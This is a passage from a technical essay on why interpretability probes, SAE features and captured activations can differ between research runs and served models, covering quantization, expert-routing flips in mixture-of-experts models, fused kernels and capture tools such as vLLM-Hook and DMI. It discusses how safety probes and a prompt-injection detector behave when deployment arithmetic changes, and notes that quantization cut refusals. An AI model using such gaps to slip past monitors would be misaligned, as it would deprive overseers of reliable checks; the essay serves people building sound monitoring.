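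A stable count of dead neurons is weak evidence that the neurons still do the same things. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, almost no neurons were dead at any precision, so the count could hardly fall, and it would rise only if rounding silenced neurons completely. The blurring that Duan measured would not change it. The count could also stay the same while different neurons died.

Their other measurements changed more. They counted the neurons that contribute strongly to an answer on a set of yes/no questions. Quantizing from 16 to 4 bits reduced the count from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B and raised it from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. In Mistral's first block, it fell from 513 to 142. Accuracy usually changed by 1 to 4 percent, but Llama-2-7B lost 14 percent on a toxicity task at 4 bits. Singh and Sajjad found no change drastic enough to advise against quantization. That is reasonable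 for someone choosing a model to deploy, but a researcher who has published a list of Mistral's important neurons should recheck the list.

The evidence for probes is stronger. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, trained linear probes to detect requests that try to extract private information from an AI agent. On Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct at 4 bits, 8 bits and bf16, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate in all but the earliest layers and 100 percent accurate in the middle layers. But a test with perfect scores can't reveal small losses. The description also doesn't specify whether the same probe was used at different precisions or a new one was trained for each. If a new one was trained for each, the result shows that the information is still readable in a 4-bit model, but not that a probe trained at another precision can read it.

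Duan's companion study reused probes from the original models on their quantized versions. Varshney reports that the study's median changes in AUROC were between −0.002 and −0.006 across 840 combinations. The information a probe needs therefore seems mostly to survive quantization, though researchers still need to check the probe's threshold on the quantized model.

A quantized model's behavior can change even when a probe still works on it. Varshney also cites a study by Kadadekar in which quantizing weights to 4 bits reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points, although text quality held up. Probes detected this damage poorly. A company's monitor could therefore still detect harmful requests after the model has become more willing to answer them. Varshney tested whether a refusal direction from the original model still controls the quantized one, but withheld the refusal rates because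 the program that labeled refusals had not been checked against human judgment.

### Models released in low precision

All these comparisons assume a full-precision original, but the official version of some open models is low-precision. Das and Fioretto ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 because that is OpenAI's default configuration. Asking which features survived quantization makes little sense for such a model unless the developer has also released a version from before quantization. Users run the 4-bit weights, so a researcher who reruns the model in bf16 is changing it from the version they use.

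How much the rerun changes depends on the format. MXFP4 stores each weight as one of a few simple values, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, and each block of 32 weights shares a scale that is a power of two. Multiplying a value by its scale gives a number that bf16 can represent exactly, so the unpacked weights are identical to the released ones. A bf16 rerun differs from the served model only in how it rounds during the computation.

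Other formats don't always unpack exactly. Suppose an integer format stores the weight 3 with a bf16 scale of 1.0078125, the next bf16 value after 1. Their product, 3.0234375, is halfway between two bf16 values, so unpacking the weight into bf16 adds a small rounding error. A serving kernel that multiplies first and applies the scale later in fp32 avoids that error, so a research run that uses the unpacked weights has slightly different weights from the served model.

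Rounding activations can make a larger difference. If a developer trained a model with 8-bit activations, the weights have adapted to that rounding. A bf16 rerun omits it, so the rerun is closer to exact arithmetic but further from the computation the developer trained and users receive. The run with the least rounding is then no longer the obvious reference, even for a question about the weights.

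A practical approach is to train probes and SAEs on activations from the released format, as Goodfire did when it collected activations for Kimi K2 Thinking from a serving engine. A researcher who needs higher-precision arithmetic can unpack the released weights and keep whatever activation rounding the developer trained with. Loading the model in a different 4-bit format to save memory would be a mistake, because it rounds the weights a second time and produces a model that neither the developer nor any user has run.

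## How expert routing in mixture-of-experts models enlarges small differences

Khatri's low flip rates come from dense models, which send every token through all of their weights. Many of the largest open models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, are mixture-of-experts models. In each of their expert layers, a small network called the router picks only a few sub-networks, the experts, to process each token. A rounding error that would hardly matter in a dense model can change which experts the router picks, so the token passes through different weights.

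### A near-tie in the router

An expert layer replaces the MLP with many smaller networks E₁, E₂ and so on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, give the form used in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The router multiplies the token's input vector x by a matrix W to get one score per expert:

s = Wx

It keeps the set T of the K experts with the highest scores. It turns those scores into weights g, and the layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs:

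gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summing over the experts j in T

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summing over the experts i in T

*RouterInterp* (2026) describes a version in which the router computes weights over all experts before it chooses among them, so the chosen experts' weights add up to less than 1. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Suppose a router picks two of four experts, and the research run and the engine compute slightly different scores.

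| Expert | Score in the research run | Score on the engine | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.000 | 2.000 | (1, 0) |
| B | 1.204 | 1.202 | (0, 2) |
| C | 1.201 | 1.203 | (2, 0) |
| D | −0.500 | −0.500 | (1, 1) |

In the research run, the router picks experts A and B, with weights 0.69 and 0.31, and the layer's output is (0.69, 0.62). In the engine, it picks A and C with almost the same weights, and the output is (1.31, 0). No score differs by more than 0.002 between the two, but the relative L2 distance between the outputs is 0.95.

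The output jumps when routing changes because an expert at the cutoff still has a substantial weight. If experts B and C are tied at the cutoff with weight g, swapping them changes the output by g(E_C(x) − E_B(x)), however small the rounding error that broke the tie. A more precise number format reduces rounding error, which makes these swaps rarer but does not reduce how much each one changes the output.

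The example exaggerates the effect on a real model. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts, and the expert at the cutoff has the smallest weight of the eight. The layer also adds its output to a residual stream that is usually larger in norm than the output. If the residual stream in the example were (10, 5) before the layer, the two runs would differ by only 7 percent after it.

*MoE Pretraining* (2026) confirms that routing flips begin at near-ties. It compared training runs that differed only in how the work was divided among machines. After 16 steps, the 10% of routing decisions with the smallest margins had flipped 65 to 130 times as often as the rest.

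### Tokens that compete for an expert

Other users' tokens can also affect routing, even without rounding differences, if the system limits how many tokens an expert may process. A fixed limit gives every expert's buffer a known size, which makes the work easier to plan.

Suppose a router assigns each token in a batch of 64 to one of eight experts. Each expert receives eight tokens on average, so a designer might set its capacity at ten. If the router assigns twelve tokens to the same expert, two exceed that capacity. Some systems drop those two, so the layer's experts add nothing to their residual streams, and others send them to the router's next choice. In both cases, how the layer processes one user's token depends on what other users wrote.

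Rules that limit or balance experts separately on each machine can change which expert is chosen even when the margin between experts is large. In *MoE Pretraining*, such rules changed 2.5 to 3.4 percent of routing decisions by step 16, while a change of layout alone affected 0.06 to 0.10 percent. The margins between experts also predicted the flips caused by these rules less well than those caused by layout. These figures come from training, so they don't give a rate for a live server.

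Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition constant, but they would not solve this problem because tokens would still compete for places in each expert. Cankaya's finding that the content of other requests doesn't matter would also not apply to an engine with capacity limits.

There appears to be no published survey of which current engines still drop tokens. The Thinking Machines experiment provides some evidence for one setup, a modified vLLM serving Qwen3-235B. Copies of the same prompt send their tokens to the same experts, so a tight capacity limit would have dropped tokens from some copies and not others. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, which suggests that the engine dropped no tokens at the batch sizes used. An operator can run a similar test by adding many copies of one prompt to a batch of fixed size. If the activations change much more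 with the copies than with unrelated prompts in their place, the engine probably has a capacity limit.

### The same weights in two engines

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measures how often routing differs between Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM 0.26 when both run the same weights in bf16. The mixture-of-experts model was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, which routes each token to 4 of 60 experts in each of 24 layers. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was the dense control. The researchers sampled 6,000 positions from 250 generated texts. At each position, they compared the two engines' log probabilities for the tokens that both ranked in their top 256.

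The engines picked different sets of experts at 3.69 of the 24 layers on average. They agreed at every layer for only 8.0 percent of positions.

| Positions compared | Standard deviation of the log-probability difference | Differences above 0.5 | Differences above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, all positions | 0.336 | 9.87% | 1.52% |
| Same experts at all 24 layers | 0.240 | 4.51% | 0.47% |
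| Different experts at one or more layers | 0.343 | 10.35% | 1.62% |
| Different experts at seven or more layers | 0.457 | 18.48% | 3.73% |

A difference of 0.5 means that one engine gives a token 1.65 times the probability that the other does. Most of the 256 candidates are unlikely tokens, so such a difference rarely decides what the model writes. Among the tokens that appear in the generated texts, about 12 million for each model, the log-odds differed by more than 1 for 1.13 percent of tokens in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.028 percent in the dense one. A change of 1 in log-odds turns a probability of 50 percent into 73 percent.

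Even for tokens where the engines used the same experts at every layer (the third row of the table), their log probabilities differed three times as much as in the dense model. One possible reason is that the engines had used different experts for earlier tokens, which changed those tokens' keys and values and so affected the current token. The researchers couldn't isolate this effect, because the engines had used the same experts throughout the preceding text for only 0.25 percent of tokens. They call routing disagreement "a major amplifier" of the differences but not their only source, and note that a causal test would require forcing both engines to use the same experts.

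Large differences could also cause some of the flips they correlate with, because a router is more likely to choose different experts if two runs already differ a lot when a token reaches it. The control is also imperfect because it is a separate, larger model rather than the same model without routing.

Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 math problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B on SGLang, then ran the text through the same model in Megatron, a training program. About 10 percent of router decisions differed between the two programs, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the rate per decision is about 15 percent. Both rates per decision are well below the 31 percent that *Prefetch-Steered Routing* reported for a model with FP8 activations.

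Ma and colleagues recorded the engine's routes during generation, so their comparison covers decode. The Qwen1.5 test compared only prefill, because vLLM processed the text before each position as a prompt and generated one token. A live conversation, which includes decode, might show more disagreement than that test did.

Flips also cluster on some tokens. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 8 percent of positions match in all 24 layers, whereas about 2 percent would if each layer flipped independently 15 percent of the time. The clustering is consistent with early flips making later ones more likely, though some tokens may just have more near-ties.

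### From flipped routes to changed hidden states

Log probabilities reflect only the changes that reach the model's output, but interpretability researchers need to know how much the activations changed. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) measured this directly in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which routes each token to six experts. The tests ran on a CPU and changed only how the program rounded and added the experts' outputs.

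In one case, the change altered each entry of layer 2's output by at most 0.038. At the next layer's router, expert 225 had ranked sixth, just 0.0034 ahead of the seventh. The scores shifted by up to 0.014, and expert 143 took its place. The first four generated tokens stayed the same, but the fifth changed, so that a sentence about sheep "in the fold" became one about sheep "in the pen". Zhu did not repeat the run with the original experts forced, so something other than the expert swap may have changed the word.

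Two runs can also produce the same text for a while despite such a difference, so matching text is not enough to show that their activations matched. In another test, Zhu changed the order of addition once, at layer 5, and inspected the cache of data that attention keeps for later tokens. About 131,000 of its 5.9 million values had changed, all in layers 6 to 42, yet the model chose the same next token. Zhu then added exactly this difference to the cache of an unmodified run. Over the next seven tokens, that run reproduced every recorded hidden state and expert choice of the altered run. This demonstrates that a difference at an earlier token can persist through the cache, which the Qwen1.5 study could only suggest.

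Zhu's rounding schemes show that rounding differences can change routes, but they don't measure how often this happens on a GPU server. When the program kept the running total in fp32 and used the model's normal bf16 expert outputs, changing the order of addition had no effect on the routes or text in any of 192 trials. Skipping the bf16 rounding of the expert outputs, which is more precise, changed at least one route in all 192. A research run can therefore take different routes from the deployed model solely because it uses extra precision.

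Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, offer a way to measure how much of a change in activations comes from routing. For two runs with inputs x and x′ and weights g and g′, the change in the experts' combined output is exactly

y′ − y = Σ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ) Eᵢ(x) + Σ g′ᵢ (Eᵢ(x′) − Eᵢ(x)),

where an expert that a run did not choose has weight 0. The first sum is the effect of routing on an unchanged input. The second is the effect of the changed input, which a dense layer would also have.

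Caruzzo and colleagues applied this measurement to seven models, comparing the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. The routing term was 8.5 to 13.9 percent as long as the layer's output, but only 1.9 to 6.1 percent as long as the residual stream. The stream was least affected in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the layer's output was also smallest relative to the stream. In a model assembled from several versions of one dense model, the routing term was just over 1 percent as long as the layer's output, probably because the experts were so alike that swapping them made little difference.

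Adding an example to the prompt probably changes routing more than rounding does, so these figures likely overstate how much switching engines changes routing at a single layer. But each figure covers only one layer, and a served activation depends on every earlier layer.

When Caruzzo and colleagues added the measured routing terms at every expert layer of three models, the models' preferred next token changed 3.1 to 4.0 percent of the time. Random noise of the same size had 58 to 74 percent as much effect. If flips between engines behave similarly, they would mostly add noise to a probe's input rather than shift it consistently in one direction.

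No published study appears to compare probe verdicts or SAE features between engines on a mixture-of-experts model, but the output measurements allow a rough guess for probes. The log-probability differences in Qwen1.5-MoE were about four times as large as in the dense control. Because a model computes its token scores from the last layer's activation, the error in that activation may also be about four times as large. If so, Khatri's rate of changed verdicts on prompts would rise from 0.14 percent to about 0.6 percent. This guess assumes a probe as robust as Khatri's and ignores the few tokens that differ far more than average.

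A probe on an early layer should be safer than one on a later layer, as long as both runs process the same text. A routing flip affects only later layers, and an activation from layer 3 depends on few earlier routing decisions. SAE features may be more fragile than probes, as they were under quantization, but that too is untested across engines.

### Recording and replaying the engine's choices

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to record the engine's choices and force the other program to repeat them. The inference engine saves which experts it picked for every token in every layer. When the training program processes the same text, it computes its own scores s but takes the set T from the record:

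gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summing over the experts j that the engine chose

The training program still computes the expert outputs and their weights, so ordinary rounding differences remain, but these differences can no longer send a token to a different expert.

Ma and colleagues designed this for reinforcement learning, where a mismatch between the two programs can make training collapse. They measured the mismatch as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

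| Model and method | KL divergence between SGLang and Megatron |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, each program routes for itself | 0.00154 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Megatron replays SGLang's routes | 0.00075 |
| Qwen3-8B, dense | 0.00064 |

Replay removed almost 90 percent of the gap between the mixture-of-experts model and the dense one. It also made tokens with very large mismatches about ten times rarer. The Qwen1.5 study lacked this kind of causal test, although this one used a different model and different software. Because replay also fixes the routes of all earlier tokens, the result is consistent with earlier flips explaining much of the difference at positions where the experts matched.

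In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested replay on the same model in two reinforcement-learning systems, and it reduced the log-probability mismatch by about 38 percent in both. This roughly agrees with Ma and colleagues' result. KL divergence grows with the square of small differences, so halving it means the differences shrink by about 30 percent.

How much replay slows training depends on the implementation. The slowdown was 3.45 percent in Ma and colleagues' test. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replay made each step 32 percent longer in veRL, an existing system, but only 1.9 percent longer in their own, which keeps the routing data on the GPUs. These figures cover whole training steps, so the overhead of recording routes on a live server could be different.

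A flip matters most in a model that picks only one expert per layer. Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B picks one of 16 and has no shared expert, so a flip replaces the layer's entire expert output. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, call replay the most important change for mixture-of-experts stability in reinforcement learning. They also made vLLM and the training program use fp32 for the same sensitive operations, including normalization, the router's softmax and additions to the residual stream. Together, these changes reduced the KL divergence to 0.00013, with a correlation above 0.9996 between the two programs' token probabilities. The report gives no KL figure for replay alone, but the combined result shows that an engine and a PyTorch-style program can agree closely on a mixture-of-experts model if engineers control both.

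Researchers can also use replay to test whether changed routes cause the damage from quantization. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, found that 4-bit quantization changed an average of 0.53 of the eight experts that OLMoE-1B-7B picks for each token in each layer. They then ran the full-precision model with the quantized model's routes. This reproduced only 2.7 percent of the loss in prediction quality, so nearly all the damage came from errors in the weights.

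*EAC-MoE* (2025) reports the opposite for Mixtral-8x7B and a DeepSeek model. Making the full-precision model use the experts selected in the quantized model made its predictions significantly worse. Mixtral uses only two experts per token, so each swap replaces more of the output, but that doesn't explain the DeepSeek result. The effect of a changed route seems to depend on the model and the quantization method, so researchers need to test it for the model they study.

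Swapping experts can undermine an explanation that names particular experts, even if it barely affects predictions. Suppose a researcher finds that expert 225 helps a model complete sentences about sheep, but the engine often sends the tokens in those sentences to expert 143. The served model may write the same sentences, but the explanation would describe a computation that didn't happen.

With replay, the researcher could run the published weights in ordinary PyTorch code and still send each token through the same experts the engine used. A useful experiment would compare activations saved from the engine with those from two research runs on the same text, one that computes its own routes and one that replays the engine's. If the replay run's activations are much closer to the engine's, routing explains most of the difference. Running the same probes on all three would give the missing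 flip rates for mixture-of-experts models. The researcher should first check that replaying the research run's own routes leaves its results unchanged, as Sakthivel and colleagues did.

Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. One byte is enough to identify an expert, so a token's full route takes 384 bytes, while its residual stream at a single layer takes 4,096 bytes in bf16. An operator could therefore save routes for far more traffic than it could save activations for.

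The engine should save which experts it used as well as the router's scores. ZAYA1-8B, for example, adds a balancing term to the scores before it selects an expert, so it doesn't always use the expert with the highest router score.

Even with replayed routes, the research run would differ from the served one because it would still use its own arithmetic to compute the weights on the experts and the cached keys and values. In an activation-patching experiment, fixed routes would also block any change in routing that the patch should cause.

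## Whether fused kernels still expose the tensor a method needs

Comparing activations from a research run and an engine only makes sense if both hooks captured the same quantity, but an engine may never store that quantity as a tensor. GPUs spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory, so a fused kernel saves time by not writing its intermediate results to memory, which means a hook can't read them.

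### What one layer writes to memory

In vLLM's code for Llama, each layer receives the residual stream r and the previous layer's MLP output h, which the engine has not yet added to the stream. The layer then computes

r₁ = r + h, n₁ = norm(r₁)

a = Attention(n₁)

r₂ = r₁ + a, n₂ = norm(r₂)

h′ = MLP(n₂)

and returns h′ and r₂. One kernel can do both steps on the first line, and another both steps on the third. The MLP expands n₂ into two vectors of 14,336 numbers, called gate and up. Each neuron's value is SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

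The table combines this code with the fusions listed in vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes*.

| Tensor | Where it is without further fusion | What further fusion can do |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before attention (r₁) | Second output of the first normalization | The kernel still writes it |
| Queries, keys and values | One merged tensor | Skip some intermediate versions of queries and keys |
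| Attention weights | Usually nowhere | No change |
| Attention output (a) | Output of the attention block | With several GPUs, leave the combined output unwritten |
| Residual stream after attention (r₂) | Second output of the second normalization | The kernel still writes it |
| Normalized vectors (n₁, n₂) | First output of each normalization | Write only an FP8 or 4-bit version |
| MLP activations | Input to the MLP's last matrix | Write only an FP8 or 4-bit version |
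| MLP output (h′) | First output of the layer | With several GPUs, leave the combined output unwritten |

The residual stream is the safest tensor to use because later layers take it as input, so the engine has to store it. Fusion is more likely to make individual neuron values unavailable. If a kernel combines the activation function with quantization, the 16-bit neuron values never reach memory. A researcher who wants to set three neurons to 10, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did, would then have to write 8-bit codes and account for their scale.

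The quantization fusions apply only to models that compute in a low-bit format, and vLLM turns some of them on automatically under certain conditions. An operator can switch each fusion off, but PyTorch's compiler may still fuse the operations, leaving no separate tensor. According to vLLM, the compiler generates a fused kernel for normalization and quantization on NVIDIA GPUs that is faster than vLLM's custom one.

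### When server load changes which tensors exist

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their partial results after attention and again after the MLP. vLLM can fuse this addition with the residual addition, the normalization and, in some models, quantization. By default, it does so on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but only when the tensor is small enough. For two GPUs, the limit is 64 MB. Each token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B takes 8,192 bytes in bf16, so that allows about 8,000 tokens per step.

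A decode step for forty chats is far below that limit, so the kernel writes the updated stream and its normalized version but not the MLP's combined output. A step that processes several long prompts could exceed the limit, in which case the engine adds the partial results in a separate operation that does write the combined output. A researcher studying what each MLP contributes might find that output during a large prefill but not during the decode steps that follow.

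Some other optimizations also apply only at certain step sizes. On some AMD GPUs, vLLM fuses the rotation that encodes token positions with the cache write, but only in steps of up to 256 tokens. An optional feature called sequence parallelism applies only to large steps. In those steps, each GPU adds and normalizes only its share of the tokens, so a tool that reads one GPU's copy at that point would miss the rest.

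Turning compilation off removes most of these fusions, because the model then runs as ordinary PyTorch operations. Some remain because, for some models, vLLM directly calls the kernel that combines GPU communication with normalization. Whether the operations are fused also depends on load. For example, vLLM's *fused_allreduce_gemma_rms_norm*, which covers Gemma's version of the normalization, uses separate operations when the batch is too large.

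A capture tool can also force the compiler to write a tensor to memory. DMI (Deep Model Inspector), built by Yu and colleagues, does this for each captured tensor by inserting its capture points before vLLM compiles the model. The extra write can prevent a fusion and add a rounding step. In their test on Qwen3-0.6B, capturing queries or keys changed the model's output in bf16 but not in fp32, which suggests that rounding caused the change. A model this small fits on one GPU, so the test probably didn't involve the communication fusions.

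This effect is small compared with that of quantization, but it means a researcher can't always observe the exact computation the engine would have done without the hook. A monitor that stays on avoids this problem because its hooks are part of the deployed computation.

### Why the attention weights are missing

An 8,192-token prompt has 8,192² attention weights per head, including the zeros for later tokens. For the 32 heads in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that is 2.1 billion numbers, or 4.3 GB in bf16. FlashAttention, the design behind most modern attention kernels, avoids storing them by reading keys and values in blocks and keeping running totals.

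Suppose a token attends to three tokens with values v₁, v₂ and v₃, and the exponentials of its scores are 1, 3 and 4. The weights are then 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8. If the first block contains two tokens, the kernel computes the sum 1 + 3 = 4 and the output total v₁ + 3v₂. After the second block, the sum is 8 and the output total is v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃. The kernel divides the output total by 8 and writes the result. It never computes the weight 1/8 for the first token, because it doesn't know the denominator until it has read the last block, and by then it has discarded the first token's exponential. (Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far, to prevent overflow.)

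ProjectDMX acknowledges that neither DMI nor vLLM's built-in extraction can capture attention weights from such a kernel. A researcher can recompute them from the queries and keys:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), summing over the tokens m up to i

The queries and keys must be the rotated versions that entered the attention kernel. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each key head, so the code must also match each query head to the right key head. Other models need a different formula, and vLLM's code supports models that set their own scale in place of 1/√d and models with a "sink", an extra term in the denominator for each head. If the sink's exponential in the example were 8, the denominator would double to 16, and a script that ignored the sink would compute weights twice as large as those the model used.

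Even with the right formula, recomputed attention weights are a reconstruction and may not match the ones the kernel used. The kernel may have rounded the exponentials to 16 bits before multiplying them by the values, and it summed the exponentials in a different order. If the engine stores its KV cache in 8 bits, the kernel also used rounded keys, while a hook on the key projection captures the keys before rounding.

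The engine stores each head's output, so a researcher can check the reconstructed attention weights by multiplying them by the captured values and comparing the result with that output. A wrong scale, a missing rotation or a missing sink would usually produce a large error, while rounding would produce a small one. A match doesn't prove that the weights are right, because each head's output in Llama 3.1 8B has only 128 entries, and in a longer text many different sets of weights give the same output.

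vLLM-Hook, the IBM plug-in, recomputes attention in its detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Ko and colleagues' detector measures how much attention 41 selected heads pay to the original instruction compared with the user's query, and treats a low share as suspicious. The sample configuration saves only the last token's query, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens needs about 336,000 weights in total. The score combines many weights, so small rounding errors should matter little unless it lies close to the threshold.

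The alternative is "eager" attention, which computes the full matrix of attention weights in ordinary PyTorch operations. Yu and colleagues used it to capture the weights from every head of Qwen3-0.6B on a 17-token prompt about John and Mary. In one head, each repeated name attended to its first occurrence, a pattern researchers had already described in GPT-2. The captured weights are the ones the model used in that run, but they may differ slightly from those in a normal served run, because changing the attention kernel was the second-largest source of numerical differences in Cankaya's tests.

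### Plausible vectors that are the wrong quantity

A partial sum can be harder to notice than the missing residual addition in the earlier example, which gave a relative L2 distance of 0.88. Suppose the stream after attention is (3.0, −1.0) and the MLP adds (0.5, 0.2), which is the sum of (0.3, 0.5) from one GPU and (0.2, −0.3) from another. The correct stream after the layer is (3.5, −0.8). A researcher who includes the residual addition but reads the MLP output from only the first GPU gets (3.3, −0.5). The relative distance is only 0.10, which the researcher might attribute to quantization.

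Adding the streams from both GPUs gives (6.5, −1.8), which is wrong because each GPU holds a full copy of the stream before the MLP, so the total counts that copy twice. The researcher has to sum the MLP's partial outputs first, then add the pre-MLP stream once. vLLM-Lens reads the residual stream from a single GPU, which is correct once the GPUs have combined their results.

Queries, keys and values must be joined end to end instead of added, because each GPU computes complete vectors for some of the heads. vLLM merges the three projections, so a script should split each GPU's vector into queries, keys and values before joining the parts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the merged vector has 4,096 query entries, 1,024 key entries and 1,024 value entries. On two GPUs, each holds 2,048, 512 and 512 of these. If a script joins the two merged vectors first and takes the first 4,096 entries as the queries,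 it gets the first GPU's queries, keys and values followed by half of the second GPU's queries. This raises no error because the result has the right length. DMI labels each record with the GPU it came from, but leaves the joining to the user.

A hook written for Hugging Face's Transformers code can also capture a different tensor in vLLM, even when the module name is the same. vLLM can run some models from that code, but it rewrites parts of the model as it loads. In the original code, the activation function returns SiLU(gate), and a separate step multiplies it by up. vLLM replaces the activation function with one of the same name that does both. With gate = 2 and up = 0.5, a hook on that function returns 1.76 in Transformers and 0.88 in vLLM. Both outputs are correct, and both tensors have 14,336 entries per token, so checking their shape would not reveal the difference.

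Some kernels also reuse memory. When vLLM calls the fused communication kernel directly, the input buffer contains one GPU's partial sum before the kernel runs and the updated residual stream afterwards. A hook that saves a reference to the buffer and copies it later may therefore return the residual stream labeled as the partial sum. If the batch is too large for the fused kernel, the same hook might return the partial sum. Copying the tensor as soon as the hook runs avoids this inconsistency.

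The first layer has no pending MLP output to add, so its first normalization returns one tensor instead of two. In Python, `output[1]` selects the residual stream in every other layer, but in the first layer it selects the second token's normalized vector without raising an error.

Layer numbers can be off by one. vLLM's built-in extraction numbers the output of a 36-layer model's last layer 36. Python code counts layers from 0, so the output of `layers[12]` should be number 13 in vLLM. Neighboring layers often have similar residual streams, so a probe may work well enough on the wrong layer to hide the mistake.

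To get token scores from the last-layer output that vLLM extracts, a researcher must first apply the final normalization, whose formula depends on the model. In vLLM's code, Llama multiplies the normalized vector by learned weights w, while Gemma multiplies it by 1 + w. Using Llama's formula on Gemma would make an entry with a weight of 0.2 six times too small. If Hugging Face's code has already normalized the vector, applying the step again would multiply each entry by its learned weight twice.

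To find such mistakes, a researcher can run one short prompt through both programs on a dense, unquantized model and compare every tensor the method uses. Khatri's bf16 runs differed by about 1 percent, so a researcher should look for other causes before attributing a 10 percent difference to noise. The test should also include a decode step and a prompt that exceeds the token limits for fusion, and it should use the same number of GPUs as production.

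### What vLLM's extraction, vLLM-Hook and DMI return

vLLM's built-in extraction, which borrows the path that feeds activations to draft models, is the narrowest of the three. The table describes the features that each tool's developers document.

| | vLLM's extraction | vLLM-Hook, version 1 | DMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | At selected layers | At selected layers and positions | Before and after attention |
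| Queries and keys | No | Yes | Yes, with values |
| Attention weights | No | Recomputed | Only with eager attention |
| MLP activations | No | Only with a custom hook | Yes |
| Can modify activations | No | Yes, for steering | No |

vLLM's extraction now has an option to include generated tokens. Ko and colleagues' version 1 has ready-made components for hidden states, for queries and keys, and for steering. Users can add PyTorch hooks for other tensors, but those run only with compilation off.

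ProjectDMX reports that DMI captures about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's extraction on Qwen3-4B. The claim on DMI's page that it gives access to "any internal model state", including attention patterns, is too broad given what ProjectDMX acknowledges about fused attention. According to the page, DMI is a research preview that supports the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a conference presentation, reports a survey of more than 600 papers from six AI conferences. Ko and Chen, who developed the vLLM-Hook plug-in, count 12.23 percent of the methods as supported by vLLM's extraction and 100 percent as supported by their own tool. The first figure is plausible because the extraction can't modify activations or return attention. The second presumably includes methods that would require users to write new hooks, since the plug-in has only a few ready-made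 components.

The developers have published little about numerical agreement. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, which describes an earlier version of the plug-in, calls the plug-in's all-token capture "numerically equivalent" to vLLM's extraction. If so, the two tools probably read the same tensor. But both read it from vLLM, so their agreement doesn't show that the tensor matches one from a research run. Yu and colleagues tested whether capturing a tensor with DMI disturbs the model's output, but a hook could leave the output unchanged and still save the wrong tensor.

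DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* argues that capturing inside the engine gives researchers data from the system they want to understand. That is true, but heavy capture can change that system's speed and the sample it provides. In a prefill test by Yu and colleagues, a small set of hooks increased running time by 13 to 32 percent, while all 325 hooks, including attention patterns from eager attention, increased it by 575 to 726 percent. The connection between GPU and CPU could not carry the data fast enough.

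DMI lets the operator choose what happens then. By default, the engine waits until everything has been saved. In the other mode, the engine keeps running and DMI stops recording some requests. One option drops the newest requests first. Activations saved under heavy load in this mode are not a random sample of traffic, so estimates of how often a feature is active could be biased if they are based on them.

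### TransformerLens also changes what a hook returns

A research run can also return activations that differ from the published model's. For years, TransformerLens reimplemented each model and altered its weights on loading. These changes make some analyses easier and preserve the model's predictions in exact arithmetic, but they change the activations.

Before each block, GPT-2 normalizes a vector to n, multiplies it by learned weights g and adds a bias b. The next matrix W then computes W(g ⊙ n + b), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In one change, called folding, TransformerLens moves g and b into the matrix that follows. The matrix's output stays the same, but a hook after the normalization now returns n instead of g ⊙ n + b.

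Another change, centering, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, so each layer's contribution sums to zero. If the original stream is (3, −1, 4), its mean is 2 and the centered stream is (1, −3, 2). The relative L2 distance between them is 0.68, far more than rounding would cause. GPT-2's normalization subtracts the mean anyway, so both streams produce the same normalized vector. Llama's normalization doesn't subtract the mean, so centering would change the model's predictions.

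Whether centering affects a probe's scores depends on which activations the probe was built from. The entries of a centered activation sum to zero, so a direction computed as the difference between two classes' average centered activations also sums to zero. Adding the same number to every entry of a new activation then leaves its score unchanged, so the direction gives the same scores on the engine's uncentered activations. A direction estimated from uncentered activations may not sum to zero, so its scores can shift on centered ones.

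*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new default loading method, TransformerBridge, in April 2026. It runs Hugging Face's own code with the original weights and leaves any alterations to the user. According to the migration guide, differences between the library's rewritten models and Hugging Face's versions had been a hidden source of bugs. Older code still runs with the old loading method, so two researchers using the same version of the library can get different residual streams from the same model.

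The old weight processing is still useful for tracing how much each layer contributes to a token's score, because the original weights give wrong attributions in that analysis, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. A comparison with vLLM, however, should use the original weights. In old notebooks, turning on compatibility mode with `no_processing=True` restores the old hook names without altering the weights.

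## What speculative decoding and caching do to returned activations

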